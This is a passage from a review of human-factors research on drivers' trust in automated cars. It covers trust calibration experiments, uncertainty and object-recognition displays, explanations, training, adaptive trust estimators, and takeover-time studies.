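| Lane ends and the car must merge | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the motorway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Motorway at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Speed limit drops | 3.71 | 3.30 | 3.37 |
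| Roadworks with yellow and white markings | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.80 |

Trust rose in the two situations that all the cars could handle. It fell most for curves, where most participants had seen a car stray out of its lane. The gap between the most and least trusted situations widened from 2.2 to 2.8 points, which in Lee and See's terms is a gain in the resolution of the drivers' trust.

Trust also fell for the deer, which none of the participants encountered and none of the cars could detect. Walker and colleagues conclude that experience helps drivers judge situations they have not encountered. But the participants may simply have been told about the deer. Each event began with a presentation about partial automation, and an expert in the front passenger seat explained the car's functions during every drive. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of driving from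 that of the explanations, because no comparison group heard the explanations without driving.

Two other rows of the table show that calibration is hard to judge from ratings. Only the Mercedes could adapt to a new speed limit, yet average trust in this situation stayed above the middle of the scale, and the drop after the drive was too small to pass the study's strict statistical threshold. For night driving, the researchers interpreted the fall in trust as better understanding, but nobody had driven in the dark or measured how well the cars performed at night.

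To try to fill this gap, a second team led by Francesco Walker asked three engineers to rate from 1 to 5 how reliably the small Level 4 car they were developing for a Dutch university campus would handle nine urban situations once finished (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020, *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*). Then 62 students and university employees rode towards the same situations in a simulator, which paused before the car had to act, and rated how sure they were that the car would cope.

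The participants' and engineers' ratings differed significantly in five of the nine situations. Participants trusted the car less than the engineers did near a stationary bus, at a pedestrian crossing and at a roadblock, with a median of 3 against 4 each time. They trusted it more at a junction (4 against 3) and on a hill (5 against 4). The engineers worried that the car might not detect a lorry crossing the junction and that the hill would hide oncoming traffic. About three-quarters of the participants described the hill as safe. A road can look empty to a driver when a danger is hidden, which may be one reason why people overtrust a car in some places and undertrust it in others.

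The opinions of three engineers imagining a finished car are a weak standard, and the engineers disagreed widely about the roundabout. The statistical test nevertheless treated their median as a known value. As Walker and colleagues point out, the car was not ready for road tests and its real reliability was unknown, so the study measured the gap between the participants' opinions and the engineers'. Oddly, the participants' general trust in automated vehicles rose from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7 during the session, although they had not seen how the car handled any of the nine situations.

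### Questionnaires, glances and side tasks

Most of these scores come from questionnaires, and different questionnaires measure different things. In the best-known one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate how far they agree with statements about a system. The Ulm team used shortened German versions with five or seven statements, and the comparison with the engineers used a modified version with seven. Critics cited in *From Overtrust to Distrust* object that the scale borrows terms from trust between people, and that some of its statements imply that a machine might deceive its user. The Korean team used a newer nine-item scale, which includes statements about understanding the system. A driver's score on those statements could rise with practice even if their confidence in the car's abilities stayed the same.

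Questionnaires also interrupt the drive, so researchers look for signs of trust in behaviour, such as how often a driver looks at the road. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, Hergeth and colleagues (2016) found a strong tendency for drivers who reported more trust to monitor the road less often. But drivers can look away for other reasons, so their glances can suggest more trust than they feel. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues, people who saw a display of how well the car could cope trusted the car less than others did, yet they also looked at the road less, perhaps because they were relying on the display to warn them. They also took over faster when they had to.

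Another sign of trust is how willingly a driver works on something else. The Korean students did the same kind of visual search task as Beggiato and Krems's drivers, and those who reported more trust found more targets per second (a correlation of 0.43). The reported probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance is below 0.001, but with 26 independent people it would be about 0.03, so the analysis probably counted each student several times. The students were also told to score as highly as they could, which makes their scores a poor measure of willingness. Beggiato instead took a slower pace as a sign that a driver was aware of a possible hazard. A fast pace could therefore mean trust, practice, obedience to the instructions or a failure to notice what is ahead.

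Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared what people say with what they choose. They showed 42 students videos of an automated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down lorry. Half the students began each session with ten videos in which the car succeeded, to make them overtrust it, and the other half began with ten in which it failed. Both groups then watched 20 more videos per session, with the car succeeding in 95 percent of them in one session, 80 percent in another and 70 percent in a third. Each video paused before the outcome so that the students could say whether they would take over, and they could change their answer afterwards.

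Stated trust adjusted quickly. It averaged 1.6 to 1.8 out of 7 after ten failures and 3.3 to 3.9 after one more video. Over the 20 videos it followed the car's success rate, and the ten opening videos made no significant difference to the overall score. By contrast, students who had started with successes more often made a first choice that matched what the car went on to do, and those who had started with failures more often changed their minds. The success rate made no significant difference to either measure.

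Ayoub and colleagues suggest that earlier learning can bias people's decisions even after their stated trust has adjusted. That would be important, because decisions are what cause crashes. But their main measure of behaviour counts a takeover just before a failure as agreement with the car, so it reflects good judgement as well as trust. Bad weather accompanied every failure and only a few of the successes, so a student could have learned to take over in fog without thinking about the car.

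The opening videos were also evidence of how reliable each car was. A student who saw ten failures and then the 95 percent car had watched it succeed in 19 of 30 videos (63 percent), while one who saw ten successes and then the 70 percent car had watched it succeed in 24 of 30 (80 percent). Anyone who kept count would have had good reason to be warier of the supposedly better car. The apparent bias in the students' choices may partly be because they gave the earlier videos more weight when choosing than when rating.

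Other work also casts doubt on whether a trust score predicts what a driver will do. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied how users and non-users of cruise control reacted when it failed. The users' mental model of the system influenced their reaction. The study found no effect of trust, but with only 26 participants it could easily have missed a modest one. In an older simulator study by Rajaonah and colleagues (2006), a lorry cut in front of a car that was using cruise control. The drivers who braked in good time reported high trust in how they and the system worked together, but not in the system itself. Asking only about trust in the car would not have distinguished these drivers from the others.

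### Safe cars that fail often

In Ulm, a driver who crashed would have lost only their Tetris score and with it the chance of a prize. Because a simulator poses no real danger, a high trust rating there may mean only that the participant expects the simulated car to perform well. The Dutch drivers were in real traffic, but an expert sat beside them whose job included preventing dangerous situations.

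Exposure was also short, averaging about two hours per participant in simulator studies of trust, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. Even Beggiato's ten drives totalled only about seven hours. Many of the participants were students in their early twenties, who are not typical buyers of expensive new cars. Asking about trust repeatedly may also change it. Participants in the first Ulm experiment rated their trust 12 times in one session, which probably made them think about the car's trustworthiness more than a commuter would.

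These experiments differ from ordinary driving most in how often the automation fails. In Ulm, the car malfunctioned once in 23 miles (37 km). At that rate, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month with the system on would see about 43 malfunctions in that time. Researchers have to make failures this frequent, or they would rarely observe one. The experiments can therefore show how trust changes after a failure, but not how it changes over months without one. If trust climbs during a faultless half-hour, as it did in Ulm, drivers of reliable cars may well come to trust them more than any of these participants did.

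Few of the experiments could have detected overtrust, because most had no objective figure for the car's reliability to compare with the trust scores. Ayoub and colleagues set the car's success rate in advance, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 has no agreed equivalent in percent. Their students could rank a better car above a worse one and still trust both too much.

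## Experiments with displays, explanations and training

A carmaker can try to correct a driver's mental model with instruction or practice before the first trip, or with displays, explanations and messages on the road. Several experiments on these methods used a simulated car that never made a mistake. Because participants never had a reason to trust the car less, these experiments can show that a method raises trust, but not that it calibrates trust.

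Suppose drivers rate their trust from 1 to 7 just before the car has to act. The table compares two invented displays.

| | Trust when the car is about to cope | Trust when the car is about to fail |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 5 | 5 |
| Display A | 6 | 6 |
| Display B | 6 | 3 |

Display A makes drivers more trusting just before a failure, which is worse than having no display, while display B helps them tell when to be careful. A researcher who tested only situations the car can handle would give both displays the same score.

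### Showing how sure the car is

A display can show the automation's confidence, for example with a bar that shrinks as fog thickens, so that the driver can watch the road more closely when the bar is short. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested whether this kind of information helps, because they reasoned that drivers who think the automation is infallible will misuse it. Helldin and colleagues ran an experiment in simulated snow the same year, using a display that changed with how far ahead the car could see.

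Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, write that both experiments improved drivers' awareness of the situation and their knowledge of the car's limits, and that trust rose in both. Wintersberger and Riener (2016), in *Trust in Technology as a Safety Aspect in Highly Automated Driving*, write instead that trust fell in Helldin's. A driver who learns that the car's sensors can barely detect anything through the snow ought to trust it less, so a fall in trust would not count against the display. Helldin's drivers had to take over from a car that could not always cope, so the experiment tested more than whether the display reassured them.

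These displays need software that can measure its own uncertainty. In a simulator, researchers can calculate it from the programmed snow, but a real car has to estimate it from its sensor data. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes how a car could do this. Driving software usually works in stages: perception identifies objects on the road, prediction estimates how they will move, and decision chooses how to steer and brake. If perception passes on only its best guess, the later stages treat that guess as fact.

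In their example, a car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The software detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the perception software gives a 30 percent chance that the indicator is flashing, and that drivers turn 90 percent of the time when indicating and 5 percent of the time when not. If the perception software outputs only "not indicating", the predicted chance of a turn is 5 percent and the car drives on. If it outputs the 30 percent probability instead, the predicted chance of a turn is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 30 percent, which is high enough to justify slowing down.

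McAllister and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The input may be noisy, as with an over-exposed camera image, which more training data will not make clearer. It may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case more data does help. One way to detect unfamiliar input is to run the same image through the neural network several times, switching off different random parts each time. If the outputs vary widely, the network has probably not learned enough about that kind of scene.

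Drivers can see fog and low sun for themselves, and may guess that the cameras are working poorly. They get no such clue when the software encounters an overturned lorry for the first time, because they recognise the lorry at once. An uncertainty display would help most in this case, but only if the software detects that the lorry is unfamiliar. McAllister and colleagues warn that existing approximations can understate uncertainty. In 2017 they knew of no research on passing uncertainty from the perception stage to the prediction stage, and they expected this to be extremely hard to compute in real time.

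A display that misses too many failures can do harm, because drivers may relax whenever it shows no warning. Suppose a car fails ten times, and drivers without a display catch seven of those failures and miss three. With a display, they catch 90 percent of the failures it flags and 20 percent of the rest. They then miss 2.4 failures on average if the display flags eight of the ten, but 4.5 if it flags only five.

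Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, doubt that a failing system can usefully diagnose itself. They point out that a display shows the present state and does not predict that the car will be unable to cope a fraction of a second later. They add that cars often indicate that they have detected the lane markings and still drive out of the lane.

### Showing what the car has detected

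A display can instead show which objects the software has recognised and let the driver work out what it is missing. *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (Yang, Inoue and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this with 18 people aged 20 to 25 in a simulated Level 2 car. For one group, a head-up display drew a box around every object the software recognised. The researchers had trained the software to recognise cars, buses and lorries but not motorcycles or traffic cones, so an attentive driver could notice that motorcycles and cones never got a box.

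Each participant drove twice along a main road at 60 km/h. The car passed several harmless hazards in the next lane, such as a motorcycle or a row of cones. A real hazard appeared near the end of each drive. In one drive a car pulled out of a side road into the participant's lane, and in the other the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed cones. The participant had to brake, or steer around the cones, to avoid a collision.

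Drivers with the display formed a better mental model. They were more aware that the system could not recognise motorcycles or bicycles, or deal with them safely. But they did not intervene faster than drivers without it, either for the car (p = 0.56) or for the cones (p = 0.64). Some said afterwards that they had been looking at the display when the hazard appeared. The groups did not differ on any of the six questions about trust, such as whether the system was reliable.

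The two groups also gave similar answers about whether the car could cope with cones or with vehicles pulling out. Yang and colleagues suggest that people without the display had learned about these limits by encountering the hazards. If so, the display is most useful for hazards that a driver has not yet met.

The study tested both situations the car could handle and situations in which it failed. However, the study was small, and only the answer about recognising motorcycles remains significant if the significance threshold is tightened to account for all 18 questions. The researchers also explained the display to the group that used it, which may have taught that group about the system's limits.

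Carsten and Martens had already raised two objections to showing so much detail at Level 2, after looking at a Tesla display that drew the surrounding traffic. They argued that drivers find it hard to work out what a car has *not* detected, and that studying the display takes their eyes off the road. They thought it was better suited to building trust than to keeping drivers ready, and more appropriate for Levels 3 and 4. Yang's participants worked out that motorcycles were missing from the display, which weakens the first objection, but their comments about watching it support the second.

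Simpler information may work better. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on adaptive cruise control in which a display showed the gap to the vehicle ahead and how soon the two would collide. Drivers braked faster and more consistently, and avoided collisions. This display gave drivers what they needed to decide whether to brake, whereas with the boxes they had to notice that something was missing and work out what that meant.

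For calibrating trust, Carsten and Martens recommend an interface with four qualities:

- Observability: the driver can tell whether the system is on and getting the information it needs.
- Predictability: the driver can tell whether the car will cope with what is coming.
- Directability: driver and car can each influence what the other does.
- Timeliness: information arrives early enough for the driver to act on it.

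They found that some cars of the time fell short on the first. When lane keeping stopped working, a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey, and in some cars no sound accompanied the change. A driver who was watching the road, as Level 2 requires, would probably miss it.

Their most far-reaching advice is to let drivers switch a system on only where it works well, using maps or sensors to check the road. Drivers would then have fewer limits to remember. However, the authors argue that more reliable systems make drivers more comfortable and trusting but slower to respond, so surprises become rarer and more serious.

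### Explaining what the car does

Du and colleagues tested whether the timing of an explanation matters. In a simulator, 32 people each took four drives in a Level 4 car that did something unexpected three times per drive, such as slowing down or changing its route. On one drive the car explained itself aloud 7 seconds before acting ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."). On another it explained within a second after acting, and on a third it gave no explanation. On the fourth it announced its plan and asked for permission.

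Participants gave the highest trust ratings when the explanation came first. Explanations given afterwards did not help, and when the researchers averaged the ratings for the two timings, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.48). Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly between the drives. Participants ranked the car that asked for permission about as trustworthy as the one that explained itself in advance, but they rated it lower for trust and thought it less intelligent.

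The car acted reasonably every time, so the experiment tested whether explanations raise trust, not whether they help people calibrate it. It doesn't show whether a confident explanation 7 seconds before a mistake would have reassured people just as much. The events also differed between the drives, which could account for some of the difference in trust. The drive with advance explanations included an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the drive without explanations included a swerving vehicle and a more efficient route.

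Drivers may not drive most safely with the explanations they like best. Du and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015), who compared explaining why the car acted ("obstacle ahead", for example) with explaining how ("the car is braking"). People felt most positive when they heard only why, but drove most safely when they heard both and least safely when they heard only how. In 2018, Körber and colleagues explained takeover requests after issuing them. Participants felt that they understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more.

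Explanations compete with driving for attention. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance*, tried to avoid this by having 41 novices watch an automated car drive a simulated racetrack before they drove it themselves. One group watched without explanations. The others heard or saw where the car should go, and some also heard why. The content of the explanations and whether people heard or saw them affected how well participants then drove, partly because some formats overloaded them. Because participants were learning to race rather than to judge when automation fails, the results apply to the form of an explanation and provide little evidence about how to calibrate trust.

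Language models let drivers ask questions, but they can give fluent answers that are wrong. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) showed five traffic scenes to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA explained the car's actions correctly when the questions were straightforward, but gave false explanations when a question contained a false premise, such as asking why the car was turning left when it was turning right. LLaVA is old by the standards of 2026, and five scenes cannot establish an error rate. Still, drivers with a wrong mental model are the most likely to ask such questions, and an explanation that accepts the false premise would strengthen their mistake.

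*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers cars that hold a conversation, remember earlier trips and adapt to the driver's replies. The paper reports no new experiment, but it identifies several ways conversation could miscalibrate drivers' trust. Plausible wording can change a driver's confidence without any change in the car's competence. Someone who gets good restaurant or route advice might start to trust what the same voice says about driving. After a driving error, a skilful apology might restore trust before anyone has fixed the fault.

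Feng proposes investigating whether trust in a car's advice spreads to its driving, and suggests varying the quality of the two separately. An experimenter could give some drivers a car that advises very well but drives badly, give others the reverse, and record when each group takes over. If good advice made drivers slower to intervene when the car drove badly, the conversation would be causing overtrust.

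### Training before the first drive

Carsten and Martens note that pilots train on each type of aircraft they fly, while drivers normally get no training on a particular car. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that about 40 percent of people don't read the owner's manual and the rest read only about half of it. A correct description can still help if it reaches the driver. In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, correctly informed drivers became more careful where the cruise control was less capable, even on their first drive, which is good evidence of calibration.

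The Ulm experiment, in which preparation seemed to prevent a dip in trust after a malfunction, is harder to interpret. Steady trust was justified because the car stopped safely by itself. But if a Level 2 car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, drivers should trust it less, and training that kept their trust steady would mislead them.

*Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation* (Miller, 2022) proposes a direct test of practice with failures. One group would train in a simulator on routine situations only. The other would also meet ice, fog and obstacles, including cases where the system misses a hazard or reacts to one that isn't there. About a month later, both groups would drive through routine and extreme situations, some from the training and some new. Miller predicts that the second group will have more accurate mental models and better calibrated trust, but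 the paper contains no results.

The new situations matter because a driver who has practised with a fallen rock might not expect trouble from a parked lorry, and no course can include every hazard. Forgetting is also a problem, as it was in Beggiato's road study. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month in a car that fails once every 10,000 miles would go ten months on average before the first failure after training, so a test after one month may overstate the benefit.

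Miller uses anti-lock brakes as an example of what can happen without training. When the brakes were new, drivers who did not know how they behaved failed to get the full safety benefit. Some were so surprised that they counteracted the brakes, which were working correctly, and caused crashes or made them worse. Drivers may therefore need to practise with automation that does the right thing in an unexpected way, as well as with automation that fails.

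Practising takeover requests, a narrower kind of training, can teach a Level 3 driver what the signal sounds like and how to respond. At Level 2 it could backfire, because a driver who has practised only with requests may learn to wait for one. Level 2 practice should therefore include failures without any signal, in which the driver has to notice the hazard and act.

### Estimating trust during the drive

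Training and fixed displays are the same for every driver, although one may trust the car too much and another too little. Some researchers want the car to estimate each driver's trust and adjust its messages. Akash, Jain and Misu built such a system for hands-off city driving (*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, 2020). It can switch on augmented-reality cues, which add information to the driver's view of the road. These cues help the driver understand the car but also increase workload.

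The system cannot observe trust or workload, so it treats each as a hidden state that is either low or high and keeps a running probability for it. Mathematically, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the state of the world is uncertain and the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Here is one cycle with invented numbers:

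1. *Prediction.* The system starts with a 60 percent probability that the driver's trust is high. The car has been driving well, so high trust stays high with a probability of 95 percent and low trust becomes high with a probability of 15 percent. The new estimate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 63 percent.
2. *Signals in.* The system records whether the driver leaves the automation on at the next junction, and whether they are looking at the road, a vehicle, a pedestrian, the pavement or something else.
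3. *Updated estimate.* Suppose drivers with high trust leave the automation on 95 percent of the time and those with low trust 60 percent of the time. If this driver leaves it on, the estimate rises to 73 percent. If the driver takes over, it falls to 18 percent. The system estimates workload from gaze in a similar way.
4. *Comparison with capability.* The car is approaching a junction where its reliability is low. High trust there would be overtrust, and the system puts its probability at 73 percent.
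5. *Message out.* The cues would cut the probability of overtrust to 50 percent but raise the probability of high workload from 20 to 35 percent. If overtrust costs 1 point and high workload half a point, the expected cost is 0.83 without the cues and 0.68 with them, so the system switches them on.

At a junction full of pedestrians, the cues might raise the probability of high workload from 40 to 95 percent. The expected cost would then be 0.93 without them and 0.98 with them, so the system would leave them off and the driver would get no help at the more difficult junction. A designer who gave overtrust a higher cost would get the opposite result, so the system's behaviour depends heavily on how the designer weighs the two risks.

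In the third step, a takeover changes the estimate a lot, but leaving the automation on changes it little, because most drivers leave it on most of the time. This is another weakness, since a careful driver may go for an hour without needing to intervene and give the system hardly any evidence. Akash and colleagues also assume that trust affects only reliance and that workload affects only gaze, which they acknowledge conflicts with earlier research. The system would therefore count reliance as trust even when the driver relied on the automation without trusting it.

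Akash and colleagues fitted their model, which covers cars of low, medium and high reliability, to data from a simulator study. Azevedo-Sa et al. (2020) tested whether messages can both raise and lower drivers' trust in Level 3 cars. Their system encouraged drivers whose trust was too low and warned those whose trust was too high. Trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, and the periods when trust was too low or too high became about 40 percent shorter on average.

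A 40 percent cut in the time that drivers' trust is wrong is better evidence of calibration than any rise in average trust. But it is an incomplete measure of safety, because it doesn't show how many failures drivers would catch. If a driver's trust is wrong for ten minutes of a trip, the cut leaves six minutes, which could include the approach to a stopped vehicle.

Other projects use more signals. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) reports good predictions from bodily signals but concludes that the predictions need to improve before cars can use them. Estimators also have to account for changes in a driver's trust over time. *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, a Purdue University thesis, compared two simulator sessions a week apart and found that trust changed differently in each, although a single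 model might capture both patterns.

A car's messages can make it harder to tell whether a driver is ready to take control. In an example from Feng, a car nearing roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may just be complying. A system that estimates readiness could confuse the two if it was trained on glances from drivers who looked up unprompted.

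All these systems also need information about how reliable the car is at that moment. In a simulator the researchers set the reliability, but on the road the software may not detect its own errors. Engineers know some limits in advance, such as the speed above which Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, and a car could warn drivers of those limits without detecting any particular obstacle. But on a fast motorway the warning about stationary vehicles would apply almost all the time, and Wintersberger and Riener caution that drivers may stop paying attention to a message they have seen repeatedly.

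## Takeover experiments on alertness, attention and time

A driver whose trust matches what the car can do still has to take the controls in time. Researchers have mostly studied this with one standard experiment. A participant sits in a simulator and either watches the road or does something else while the simulated car drives itself. The car then issues a takeover request, often because something is blocking the lane ahead, and the participant has a set time budget to respond.

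In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study from December 2025, participants read a text on a side screen while the car drove. When the car encountered a situation it could not handle, it showed an alert on that screen and played an audio prompt. Participants then had 8 seconds to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button on the wheel.

Researchers measure how quickly and how well participants respond. They commonly judge quality by whether the car hits anything, how sharply the driver brakes or steers, and the minimum time to collision during the takeover. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from a stopped vehicle, has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

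### The steps of a takeover

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) divide a takeover into stages. The driver notices the request, makes sense of the situation, chooses a response, moves hands and feet to the controls, and steers or brakes. Researchers can time the visible steps, such as when the eyes reach the road and when the hands reach the wheel, but they have to infer when the driver understood the situation and made a decision.

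Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many count an input once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10 percent of its travel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) prefer this definition to one based on when the hands return to the wheel. Drivers seem to reach for the wheel largely by reflex, and the time this takes varies little between scenarios. Their first deliberate input depends more on what they have understood of the situation.

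Drivers may not look at the road immediately after a takeover request. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 study in which drivers directed 75 percent of their gaze at the road during manual driving and 41 percent during automated driving. After a takeover request, the share of gaze on the instruments rose to 40 percent, and it fell below 30 percent only once drivers had resumed manual control.

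### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, the team averaged the differences from studies that had compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Compared with | Average change in takeover time |
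|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | Shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | No handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed* | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic* | No traffic | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | Request the driver could not anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request | No request | −0.58 s |
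| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound or vibration* | Visual request only | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

These differences come from different sets of studies, so adding them up would not predict the takeover time of, say, a driver holding a phone in traffic. To make such predictions, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts 2.15 seconds for a driver doing a visual task without a handheld device when an urgent, audible request arrives at Level 3 or above. With a handheld device, the prediction rises to 2.71 seconds.

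Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people generally react more slowly, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over quickly even when they don't have to. They may also get less absorbed in other tasks.

The average takeover times probably make drivers look faster than they are. Participants who did not react before the collision had no takeover time to record, so the averages exclude the slowest people.

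### Drivers use the time they have

Drivers with more time take longer to resume control, but not necessarily because they are less able to respond. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how quickly a driver can act and how quickly the driver wants to. With time to spare, people check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

Eriksson and Stanton found the same pattern in a 2017 review of 25 earlier studies, whose results Zhang and colleagues summarise. The most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, and drivers took over after an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively, or 38 to 51 percent of the time available. Drivers can take far longer when there is no urgency. In a 2018 experiment by Politis and colleagues, participants had a 60-second countdown before automated driving ended, and they took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

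Whether a given takeover time is short enough depends on the time budget and the car's speed. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* issues a request *T* seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, and the driver starts braking after *t* seconds. To stop just short of the obstacle, the car must decelerate at *v*/(2(*T* − *t*)). For a car at 120 km/h (33 m/s) and a budget of 7 seconds, this gives:

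| Driver starts braking after | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 167 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 117 m | 4.8 m/s² |
| 5 s | 67 m | 8.3 m/s² |
| 6 s | 33 m | 16.7 m/s² |

An ordinary car can brake at roughly 8 to 9 m/s² on a dry road, so the driver who waits 5 seconds can only just stop in time, and the one who waits 6 seconds can avoid the obstacle only by steering.

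A substantial minority of drivers may be unsafe even when the average driver is safe. In dense simulated traffic, participants in a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues took about 3.5 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and a log-normal curve is a common shape for such data. If the times follow a log-normal curve with this average and spread, about 11 percent of drivers would need more than 5 seconds, and about 1 percent would need more than 7.

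Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control. Liang and colleagues found that experimenters recommended between 5 and 15 seconds, and that even some who used 7 seconds doubted it was enough. In 2013, Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation around them. For the studies with usable figures, Liang and colleagues calculated that drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, with an average of 6 seconds left over.

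Those 6 seconds are a weak guide to the best time budget, because the recommendations depended on which budgets the experimenters chose to test. Of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, eight recommended the longest budget they tested or an even longer one. This is good evidence that 4 or 5 seconds is often too short, but it can't show where extra time stops helping.

Liang and colleagues think that takeovers improve as drivers are given a larger time budget for them, then slowly get worse. The improvement is well supported, but the evidence for the later decline is thinner and rests partly on the concern that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They present this pattern as a proposal for others to test. Older drivers in a 2020 study by Yin and Pan preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one, which is evidence against the proposed decline. Liang and colleagues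 favour fitting the budget to the driver and the situation, and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes doing so by adding a buffer to a predicted takeover time.

### Why a fast reaction can be a bad takeover

Drivers with a shorter time budget take over faster, but often less well. When Gold and colleagues cut the budget from 7 to 5 seconds, the average takeover time fell from 2.89 to 2.10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments, including this one, in which drivers under time pressure or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

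Suppose two drivers each have 7 seconds to avoid a stopped lorry. One swerves into the next lane after 2 seconds without checking the mirror. The other looks around, notices a car alongside, and brakes firmly after 3.5 seconds. The first driver does better on takeover time alone, but may also make a steering error that the car cannot recover from.

Measures of takeover quality can mislead too. Radlmayr and colleagues argued in 2018 that drivers often achieve a long minimum time to collision, which looks safe, by braking abruptly. Abrupt braking is uncomfortable and leaves less room for anyone following closely. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and found no agreed standard, so two teams could watch the same takeover and reach opposite conclusions.

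### Tired, drowsy and sleeping drivers

Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness from fatigue, which people often confuse. Drowsiness is a strong inclination to sleep, and it slows perception and movement. Fatigue is exhaustion, which can come from hard mental work or from watching something monotonous for a long time. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy, but long fatigue can turn into drowsiness. Supervising a car that rarely needs help is a likely cause of fatigue from monotony.

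Takeover researchers have studied alertness much less systematically than secondary tasks. Zhang and colleagues wanted to include drowsiness and the length of the automated drive in their comparison across studies, but too few studies had reported them. Their closest result is that people with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over. This probably understates the effect of sleep, because someone resting with closed eyes can think clearly as soon as they open them, while a person who has just woken may be groggy for several minutes.

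Average takeover times are especially unhelpful because they can hide rare failures. Suppose drivers have 10 seconds to take over, and 999 takeovers in 1,000 take 2.7 seconds, but in one the driver is asleep and takes 20 seconds. Only the sleeping driver fails to take over in time, yet that driver raises the average by less than 0.02 seconds, too little for any experiment to detect.

Some researchers are looking for reminders that would rouse a driver before or during a takeover request. Tang and colleagues tested peppermint scent together with sound and vibration on 60 people whom the request woke from light sleep. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tested peppermint on people who had spent 20 minutes monitoring a monotonous automated drive. The takeover request was the same beep for all participants. The experimenter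 sprayed no scent in one condition, was cued to spray it at the beep in another, and was cued 3 seconds before the beep in the third.

In the third arrangement, the scent was meant to prepare the driver before the beep signalled the need to act. A pilot test suggested that people noticed the smell about 3 seconds after the spray. In the main experiment, however, participants reported smelling it in only two of eight trials with the early cue, compared with eight of 13 with the later one. The scent is unlikely to have prepared drivers in the trials where they didn't notice it.

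The study cannot show which arrangement works best, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Technical problems left 33 usable trials out of a planned 54, from 18 people. Each arrangement also had its own traffic scenario, which could explain any difference in results. The experimenter sprayed the scent by hand, and nobody measured when it reached the driver. A carmaker that wants to use scent as an early reminder would first have to deliver it reliably in a cabin where the airflow changes and the smell of the last reminder may linger.

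Wang and colleagues checked participants' state by having them rate how sleepy they felt on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. The researchers point out that the scale does not measure where people are looking or whether they understand the traffic.

### Hands, eyes and thoughts

Zhang and colleagues compared secondary tasks and found that those with a handheld device delayed takeovers most. In Bo Zhang's own experiments, drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to perceive and mentally process the request, which may explain the delay. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently, and suggest that a mounted display could be safer.

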